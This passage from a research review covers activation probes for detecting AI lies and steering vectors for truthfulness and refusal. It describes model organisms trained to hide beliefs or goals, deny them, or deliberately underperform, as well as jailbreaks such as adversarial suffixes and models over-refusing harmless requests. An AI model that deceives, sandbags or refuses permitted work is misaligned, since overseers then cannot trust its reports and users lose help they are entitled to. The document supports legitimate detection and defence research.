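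A direction that seems to track truth might instead track how probable a text is. TruthfulQA partly rules this out, because a direction that tracked only probability would select the same popular misconceptions as standard scoring and score similarly low. TruthfulQA doesn't rule out a direction that tracks caution or denial, which would score well because many of the correct answers reject a popular belief. Al Zami and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes, classifiers trained on activations, had learned negation or text probability instead of truth.

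The direction might instead reflect the instruction to play a part. The 90% figure can't rule this out, because that test used the same pair of instructions as the training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explains 70.6% of the differences in their performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer does.

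A probe can also separate honest answers from false ones by their format. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers about 12 historical facts in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The probe then perfectly separated honest answers from lies about geography and science. This result may not show transfer to new domains, because every domain used the same template for producing lies, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template.

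These later studies mostly report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests could fail badly when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the average to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probe had not seen. Narrow training examples therefore caused the failure, at least for changes of style.

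Probes seem to transfer more easily between subjects than between kinds of lie. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that simple difference-in-means probes for truth can carry over between some factual subjects. Al Zami and colleagues tested harder transfers on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as from instructed lies to lies about insider trading. Probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of 30 combinations, they did worse than chance.

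### When the words are identical

The cleanest way to rule out the effect of wording is to compare a lie with an honest answer that uses the same words. Al Zami and colleagues did this with part of Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. In this part, a model under pressure denies knowing the answer to a question about a hazardous subject, although earlier tests showed that it knew.

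Most of these lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers don't, so checking only for a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. A probe trained on instruction pairs like those of Zou and colleagues scored 0.936 in Llama's middle layer, only slightly above that baseline. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies. At an earlier layer its AUROC was 0.109, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

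Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested directions computed from role-play by subtracting the model's average activation when it plays honest characters from its average when it plays deceptive ones. The three main versions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. Random directions reached 0.733 at the upper end of their usual range, presumably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions and almost any direction picks up some of that difference. One role-play direction, built from characters who deny what they know, had flagged 88% of the lies in the full set and 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were lies.

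Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a different contrast, between 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded private details about real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, both above the range for random directions. It was barely above that range on Qwen2.5-72B (0.602 against 0.584) and did not exceed it on Gemma-3-27B, though that test had only 34 lies.

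This is some evidence that activations can show whether a model knows an answer it denies knowing. It is weaker than the scores suggest, because a text classifier could tell the 60 answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect how the questions are written. The direction would probably also be a poor lie detector. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

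### Is the test model actually lying?

Developers can't easily collect examples of models that lie for their own reasons, so researchers often train models to lie about something and call them model organisms. In *Did you lie?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that these models may not be lying. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case it isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag it is correct. They examined seven families of open models used in earlier studies and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

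They therefore trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept only answers where the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. One model, for example, believes that the user is female. When it translates the user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine "allée", but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender. On new questions where the user's gender mattered but wasn't mentioned, the models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time.

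In the same paper, Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on ordinary prompted lying in 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave the models trivia questions with varied instructions to lie or be honest, and kept only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

Two of the detectors were activation probes. The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is trained on facts paired with honest or deceptive instructions, much like Zou and colleagues' honesty vector. The other, Did-You-Lie, uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?". Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance is again 0.5.

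| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by checking the same reasoning for the belief.

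The fall to 0.52 makes the Apollo probe look worse than it is. Its AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so its scores still carried information, but a cutoff based on ordinary answers was in the wrong place. There was also a problem with the cutoff in the original Apollo results, where the probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the cutoff from individual tokens instead of from each answer's average score. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

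Training explains only part of the probes' failure. The Apollo probe was also close to chance when Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, so it struggled with that kind of lie either way. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests its drop came from the training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

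### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The best results so far come from much larger and more varied training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In almost all of them the falsehood is visible in the conversation, as when an assistant contradicts a result it has just received from a tool. This makes the labels reliable and easy to produce. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone.

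Their main method adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, fills in "Yes." and then "No." as the reply, and subtracts one probe score from the other. The subtraction mostly cancels the effect of the conversation's subject on both scores, as it does within a contrastive pair. They tried four types of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, so it is similar to the layer-summed lie detector but trained. The most complex is a small transformer that processes many tokens and layers at once.

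One test used 90 political questions on which models from Chinese developers often give false answers that follow the government's position, without being told to lie. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This was a fairly easy version of the problem, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judging model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. An official position also has a recognisable tone, and a probe could detect that instead of the model's belief.

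Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to the check missing from the TruthfulQA experiment. They kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it to a different answer. They tested whether the probes could detect if the final answer matched the original one. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe was almost perfect, and the two types of probe that use many tokens consistently beat the simpler ones. A single direction may therefore miss some of the available information.

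They also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models, plus one of their own. Each model denied both hidden goals it had and hidden goals it did not have. The transformer probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models hiding the user's gender. These results are much better than Cooney and colleagues' results on largely the same models. The wider training data is a likely reason, although the two studies also used different questions and types of probe.

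Asking the model worked as well as reading its activations here, and had worked nearly as well for the larger models on TruthfulQA. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had been untruthful. These probabilities gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the transformer probe. The models denied their goals in words, but their probabilities still indicated that they had been untruthful, so reading the activations added little in this test.

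The probe scored only 0.63 on denials by the eighth model, which is trained to do badly at maths on purpose, but this result is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right, because the model may not believe it has this goal when it denies having it. Their own model secretly promotes a cloud company to business customers but behaves normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free-plan users, and they similarly suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free-plan users.

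Both explanations are reasonable, but any missed lie could be explained away as a missing belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the maths model further by adding an example of the deliberate bad performance to the conversation, so that the model had the evidence available when it made its denial. The probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

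## Does adding the direction make answers more truthful?

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its answer, while only reading the direction does not. When Zou and colleagues asked a model for a fact about the world, it correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted the honesty vector from its activations, it wrote that the highest mountain was in the United States. In other examples, a model that had been told to lie answered honestly when they added the vector. A few chosen examples can't show how often this works, so they also ran a larger test on TruthfulQA.

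### The comparison on TruthfulQA

The experiments used the standard multiple-choice scoring and steered the model while it computed the probability of each answer. Every method started from the same two instructions, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer".

The simplest method, activation addition, uses the difference between the last-token activations for the two instructions. Zou and colleagues tested their own variant because it did better than the original. They derived the reading vector and trained LoRRA on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so that neither would use data from TruthfulQA. The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

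| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

Activation addition and the reading vector gained 2.7 to 6.5 points. Contrast vectors gained 16.9 and 18.1 points, but needed over three times the computation for each answer. LoRRA kept about two thirds of that gain with almost no extra computation.

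Most of the improvement therefore came from methods that can respond differently to each input, rather than from pushing every activation along one fixed truthfulness direction. Contrast vectors are specific to each question, and LoRRA changes the model's weights, so its effect can also vary with the input.

Zou and colleagues found that telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its score. The contrast vector comes from the same kind of instruction, but steering isolates the instruction's effect on the activations and can add more of it than the instruction alone produces.

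Steering the 13B model with contrast vectors worked about as well as picking answers with its best reading direction, which was right 54.2% of the time. The 7B model, steered the same way, scored 11 points below its best reading score of 58.9%. So even the best steering method didn't always get a model to use all the information that could be read from it with a direction.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

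The model writes nothing in this test, and the score depends only on which of the given answers it ranks first.

Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the false answer 1 in 500, so it gets the question wrong. Steering changes these to 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 2,000,000. The model now gets the question right, but both answers have become at least a thousand times less likely. If it wrote freely, it would almost certainly produce something else, and the score would be the same whether that was a better answer, an evasion or nonsense.

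The TruthfulQA gains are therefore good evidence that steering changes how the model ranks true and false statements, but they provide no evidence about the quality of its writing. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues that the usual measures overestimate how well steering works in general. It describes a stricter evaluation by Pres and colleagues, which standardised the comparison between behaviours and added meaningful baselines. In that evaluation, steering with a difference in means affected a variety of behaviours less than earlier papers had reported.

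### Reading well is not steering well

The comparison of five ways to find a utility direction, described earlier, also comes from Zou and colleagues. Each of its three tests supports a different claim. Accurate classification shows only that the direction correlates with the concept. If adding or subtracting the direction changes what the model writes, the direction also has a causal effect. If removing the direction lowers accuracy, the direction is necessary for the task.

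Zou and colleagues also describe a recovery test, which removes a concept completely and then restores only the direction to see whether it is sufficient. Neuroscientists do something similar when they damage part of a brain, as do geneticists when they put back a missing gene.

The steering test is somewhat crude, because a continuation can be cheerful without the person being better off. It still showed that the logistic-regression direction, which classified scenarios best, barely changed what the model wrote.

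A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations for good and bad scenarios differ by 4 on average in their first number and by 1 in their second. Within each class, the first number varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 4, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The difference in means is (4, 1). If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each average difference by the variance, which gives

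$$\left(\frac{4}{4^2},\ \frac{1}{0.25^2}\right) = (0.25,\ 16)$$

The classifier relies almost entirely on the second number because that number is more reliable. If the model's later layers mainly use the first number, adding the classifier's direction will have almost no effect, however accurate the classifier is.

Classifier accuracy can also be a poor guide to which layer to steer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained logistic-regression classifiers on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for five kinds of task. The classifiers were over 93% accurate at every layer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the two layers gave similar increases (0.113 and 0.130).

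### Prompts that move the wrong way

The average score can improve even when steering fails in many individual cases. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counts these failures for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference in means from 250 contrastive pairs, added it at layer 13, and tested the steered model on 500 new questions. One set of questions tests impatience, for example by offering the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

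He measured the gap between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, $s^+$, and its score for the other answer, $s^-$. The effect of steering is the change in this gap:

$$\Delta m = (s^+ - s^-)_{\text{steered}} - (s^+ - s^-)_{\text{unsteered}}$$

If the gap is −1 without steering, the impatient answer has a probability of 27% when compared only with the patient one. Steering that raises the gap by 2 increases this probability to 73%, while steering that lowers the gap by 0.5 reduces it to 18%.

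Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and all moved the average in the intended direction. But steering had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of individual questions, depending on the type of prompt. Across behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

These figures include every decrease, however small, so many of the failures may not have changed the model's answer. A vector with random effects would move about half of the questions the wrong way, so a figure of 50% means that steering has no consistent effect on the behaviour, not that it reliably reverses it.

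More elaborate training prompts didn't solve the problem. Adding instructions or worked examples produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type of prompt was consistently better. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type was usually hard to steer with the others. Results for individual questions agreed much less, and some types of prompt tended to succeed where others failed. This suggests that an individual failure often depends on how well the vector suits the question. Braun also cites earlier work that traced part of the unreliability to models' tendency to favour particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

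Many of his questions ask the model what it would do or say, and its behaviour might not match its answers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) by applying the same vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of deriving vectors in four open models. The directions that controlled what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that controlled what they did. A vector that makes a model say it would wait for the 100 dollars may therefore not make it act more patiently.

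### Predicting success from the training pairs

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour can be steered. Researchers can measure both before steering.

The steering vector is the average of the differences within the contrastive pairs, so its length depends on how closely those differences agree on a direction. For example, the differences (2, 0) and (−1, 2) have lengths of 2 and 2.24, but their average, (0.5, 1), has a length of only 1.12 because the first numbers partly cancel. In this example, the average length of the differences is 1.9 times the length of the steering vector. If all the differences pointed the same way, this ratio would be 1.

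The ratio was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. When all the differences have the same length, the ratio equals 1 divided by their average cosine similarity to the steering vector. A ratio of 2 therefore means a similarity of 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 means an angle of about 76 degrees. Even for the easiest behaviours, the difference for a typical pair pointed in a considerably different direction from the steering vector.

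The other property is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index, which divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within a class:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If the two classes average 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2% of each class falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% of each class falls on the wrong side.

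Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well, because the method adds the same vector every time. He found little support for another possible cause, that different questions need pushes of very different sizes, because the relative spread in the lengths of the differences was similar for behaviours that were easy and hard to steer. His measures help decide which behaviours to steer, but they don't identify the questions on which steering will go wrong. The evidence also comes from only one layer of one 2023 model.

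### Predicting success from the output

Billa predicts whether steering will succeed from how close a concept already is to the model's output. His measure uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. If the activation for "Paris is the capital of" gives "France" the highest score, the lens is correct for that prompt at that layer. Billa calculates the share of prompts the lens is correct for at each layer and uses the highest share.

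He compared this number with the largest effect of steering for each of 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the concepts in the same order. On Gemma-2-2B, the lens was correct for up to 41% of the continent prompts, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.198. For "ancient" and "modern", the lens was never correct and steering had no effect.

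Many concepts, like the second pair, score zero on both measures, which makes the prediction look better than it is. When Billa kept only concepts for which the lens was correct more than 10% of the time, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models, but each of those correlations is based on only 9 to 14 concepts.

Billa's explanation is that the final step of the model is close to linear. If $C$ stands for normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix, $h$ for the activation and $d$ for the steering vector, then approximately

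$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering raises the probability of "Paris" if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. A concept can be present in the activation even if $C(d)$ doesn't give the matching word a high score. In the sequence task on Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe at layer 5 recovered the right answer for 91% of prompts, while the logit lens recovered it for none.

In a demonstration on the same model, Billa used a vector that steers from London towards Paris. It had no effect when applied at the middle layer, a common default, but at layer 22 it made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". This was successful steering by the usual measures, even though it made the answer false.

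The lens probably can't serve as a general test of whether steering will work. In Billa's experiments, it usually detected nothing in the first 70 to 80% of a model's layers, yet Braun steered some behaviours well at layer 13 of 32. Later layers can apparently turn a direction added early into a change in behaviour, even when that direction doesn't yet correspond to any particular word. Billa also tested single-token answers, and truthfulness has no single token for the lens to detect.

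### How individual prompts fail

Billa also grouped the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top prediction, using measurements such as the activation's score along the steering vector and its sensitivity to small random changes. Each group's share is given as a range because it differs between three kinds of task on Gemma-2-2B.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the measurements show |
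|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative score along the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The measurements match those of successful prompts, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random changes to the activation have a large effect on the output |
| Low engagement | About 10% | The activation has a low score and hardly responds to small changes |

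Billa interprets the wrong-direction failures as gaps in the model's knowledge, which no vector would fix. The negative score alone is weak evidence for this because, as the toy honesty example showed, zero is not necessarily the boundary between having a concept and lacking it. The near misses are easier to interpret, since the correct token was already close to the top. The groups overlap somewhat, so the shares are only approximate.

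Failures look different when the model writes whole sentences. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B-it, another small Google model, to rewrite sentences containing gender stereotypes, then sorted 47 outputs by hand. In 53% of them, making the change conflicted with staying faithful to the original sentence. In another 23%, the problems depended on the layer and on concepts being entangled there.

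In 11% of the outputs, some of the bias remained. For example, the model turned "Boys are careless" into "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility." It removed the reference to boys but applied the insult to everyone. A multiple-choice test could easily miss this kind of failure. Only 9% were unstable from too much steering, and 4% were repetitive or degenerate. The sample is small, and because every output received a failure label, these shares can't be used to estimate how often steering succeeds.

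### One vector, four tasks

Both Braun's and Billa's explanations allow that steering works when a concept lies along a suitable direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that a direction may not have one fixed meaning. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment.

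This contradicts the idea that a longer vector means more of the same concept. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. If concepts combined by addition, the sum should have steered the model toward both original tasks.

A toy network shows how strength can change a vector's meaning. Many networks contain units that put out zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Three such units can combine to give

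$$f(s) = \max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s-1) + \max(0, s-2)$$

where $s$ is the steering strength. The output is 0 at strength 0, rises to 1 at strength 1, and falls back to 0 at strength 2 and above. A second set of units with higher thresholds could respond only around strength 3. The same vector would then trigger one behaviour at strength 1 and another at strength 3. Language models contain a great many non-linear units, so it is plausible that training can find a vector that exploits them in this way.

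One objection is that Hewitt searched for unusual vectors. He found them by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train models, whereas a difference in means comes from the model's activations on real text. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector, and that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) partly supports him by arguing that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could. Hewitt also says that trained vectors steer better than differences in means while preserving text quality. The utility experiment favoured the simple average, but it didn't include vectors trained to steer, so it doesn't settle whether those work better.

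Still, the existence of such vectors doesn't show that ordinary ones behave like them. Braun's difference-in-means vectors had the intended effect on average, and easier behaviours responded quite consistently. Billa cites a 2026 study by Anthropic researchers that found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affected its behaviour. That model is much larger than the ones Billa tested. Hewitt himself accepts that adding vectors works well and that some directions may really be linear.

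His result is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that every direction represents one concept at every strength, but much weaker evidence against using steering in practice. Researchers need to test a truthfulness vector at each strength and in each combination with other vectors, because doubling its strength may not make the answers more truthful, and adding a second vector may change its effect.

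## How do models represent harmful requests, and can steering strengthen refusal?

A safety-trained model may help with a harmful request because its activations never represented the request as harmful, or because they did but this did not lead to a refusal. Zou and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023.

Researchers paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, with 64 ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations. They subtracted the harmless instruction's activations from the harmful one's in each pair, then used PCA to find a harmfulness direction, which classified over 90% of new instructions correctly.

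They then tested two jailbreaks, a short manual addition to the prompt and an adversarial suffix, which is a string of apparent nonsense that an algorithm finds by searching for text that makes models comply. Vicuna refused 65% of harmful instructions with the manual jailbreak and 16% with the suffix, but the direction still classified over 90% of instructions correctly. Vicuna was therefore complying with many requests that its activations still represented as harmful.

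The classification result alone does not establish that the direction represents harm. Instructions written for a safety test differ from real conversations in style as well as harm, so a direction that tracked only style would also score well.

### Steering Vicuna towards refusal

Zou and colleagues steered the model on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. They compared plain addition of the harmfulness direction with sign-dependent addition, which subtracts the direction from activations with a negative score. Each table cell gives the share of harmless instructions the model followed, then the share of harmful ones it refused.

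| Prompts | No steering | Plain addition | Sign-dependent addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% / 99% | 86% / 99% | 88% / 99% |
| Manual jailbreak | 98% / 65% | 95% / 78% | 96% / 84% |
| Adversarial suffix | 98% / 16% | 92% / 81% | 92% / 83% |

With the suffix, sign-dependent addition raised refusal of harmful instructions from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions followed fell from 98% to 92%. The model refused about 168 more harmful instructions and followed 15 fewer harmless ones. On ordinary prompts, the model already refused 99% of harmful instructions, so steering brought no benefit and still made it refuse more harmless ones. If a developer leaves steering on all the time, most of the added refusals of harmless instructions will occur on ordinary prompts.

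Plain addition causes over-refusal because it raises every harm score by the same amount. Suppose that, under a jailbreak, a model refuses only when the score is above 3. A harmful request scores 2, a request for a cake recipe scores −2, and a question about how to kill a computer process scores −0.5. Adding 4 changes these to 6, 2 and 3.5, so the model refuses both the harmful request and the computer question. Sign-dependent addition adds 4 to positive scores and subtracts 4 from negative ones. The scores become 6, −6 and −4.5, and the model refuses only the harmful request. But it would still refuse a harmless question that scored 0.5, because that score would rise to 4.5.

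Zou and colleagues conclude that sign-dependent addition gives the better balance. Its advantage is clear only for the manual jailbreak, where the model's refusal rate on harmful instructions was 6 percentage points higher. With the suffix, the gap was 2 points, which amounts to only five instructions.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The Vicuna results suggest that a model can represent harm without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Chat software wraps each user's message in fixed marker tokens, so the researchers could read activations at both the last token of the request and the last marker before the reply.

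At each point, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other activations by which average they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The model's mistakes, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, help show whether its activations track harm or refusal. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the last marker, activations instead grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Over-refusal in these models therefore often happens even though the activations at the end of the request mark it as harmless.

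Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the last marker. On Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer of Llama-3, the model refused 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

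To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also typical of refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

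This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no effect on that judgement, because the refusal direction may make the word "No" likely enough to hide any change.

Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard uses the same score to detect harmful requests. It averages $s$ over all layers at the end of the request and flags any request with a positive result. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and it uses activations the model already computes. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe content. The table shows the share of requests each classified correctly. The over-refused requests come from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room.

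| Model | Detector | Persuasive jailbreaks | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 93.9% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 65.0% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 75.0% | 54.6% | 91.6% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

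Latent Guard usually did better, but its errors limit what the Vicuna experiment can show. On Qwen2, almost half of the harmful requests that the model answered had activations closer to the harmless average. Some jailbreaks that use persuasion also moved activations closer to that average. Models therefore answer some harmful requests that they represent as harmful and others that they represent as harmless. Steering that relies on the model's own harm score can help only when that score is right.

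### Harm that appears during the reply

A model may represent harm only once it starts writing its reply. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived harmfulness and refusal directions from both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompt directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in some late layers. The reply directions showed the same separation. Activations moved towards harm while the model was writing harmful text, even when the request had not produced this shift.

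Chua and colleagues describe this as the model knowing what it is producing. A simpler explanation may be that the reply's harmfulness direction partly tracks subject matter, because they derived it by comparing harmful text with benign text. They did find the same structure in five model families.

Their response is to fine-tune the model so that harm and refusal occur together. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions. Training minimises

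$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the smallest similarity that avoids a penalty. If $m$ is 0.3, a prompt with a harm similarity of 0.4 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 has a loss of 0.2, all of it from the missing refusal. For harmless prompts, the loss instead penalises any positive similarity to either direction. Chua and colleagues apply the same idea to the reply, and add a further term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

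They report that this cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and that the trained models over-refused less than the originals. Training also used ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

### One kind of refusal or several?

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. But models also decline requests that are not harmful, such as questions that lack information or ask for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. They used Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

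In Gemma, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Noise may explain part of this difference, since each direction came from only 32 prompts on each side. However, the directions for safety categories resembled each other more than they resembled those for missing information or missing abilities, a pattern that noise would not produce.

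Steering with different directions still had much the same effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering made the model refuse at least 90% of the harmless prompts. It also refused nearly all of the harmful ones, so overall accuracy stayed at about 50%.

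These figures come from strong steering, which would push refusal rates towards the same maximum for most directions. But refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together when Joad and colleagues tried weaker steering. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. A direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one from questions about the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human. Directions from harmful requests produced moral objections or warnings about safety and the law.

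To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They looked for features that were active more often before correct refusals than before correct answers to harmless prompts. They found a small core of features shared across the categories and many others specific to one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers.

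Adding the average direction of ten refusal features reproduced the rise in both kinds of refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect. This supports the idea that a shared core affects whether the model refuses, while more specialised features affect how it refuses. The specialised features are harder to interpret, because some seemed to represent harm in one dataset and missing abilities in another. All three models have under 10 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues do not claim that larger models work the same way.

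### Refusal steering as a defence

Steering towards refusal can be mild enough that a model still answers some requests. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) derived a vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts and added it to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during the first few tokens of each reply. They call this refusal activation steering. They tested it on WildJailbreak, which contains 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past safety training and 210 harmless prompts that look similar.

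| | No steering | Safety instruction | Steering |
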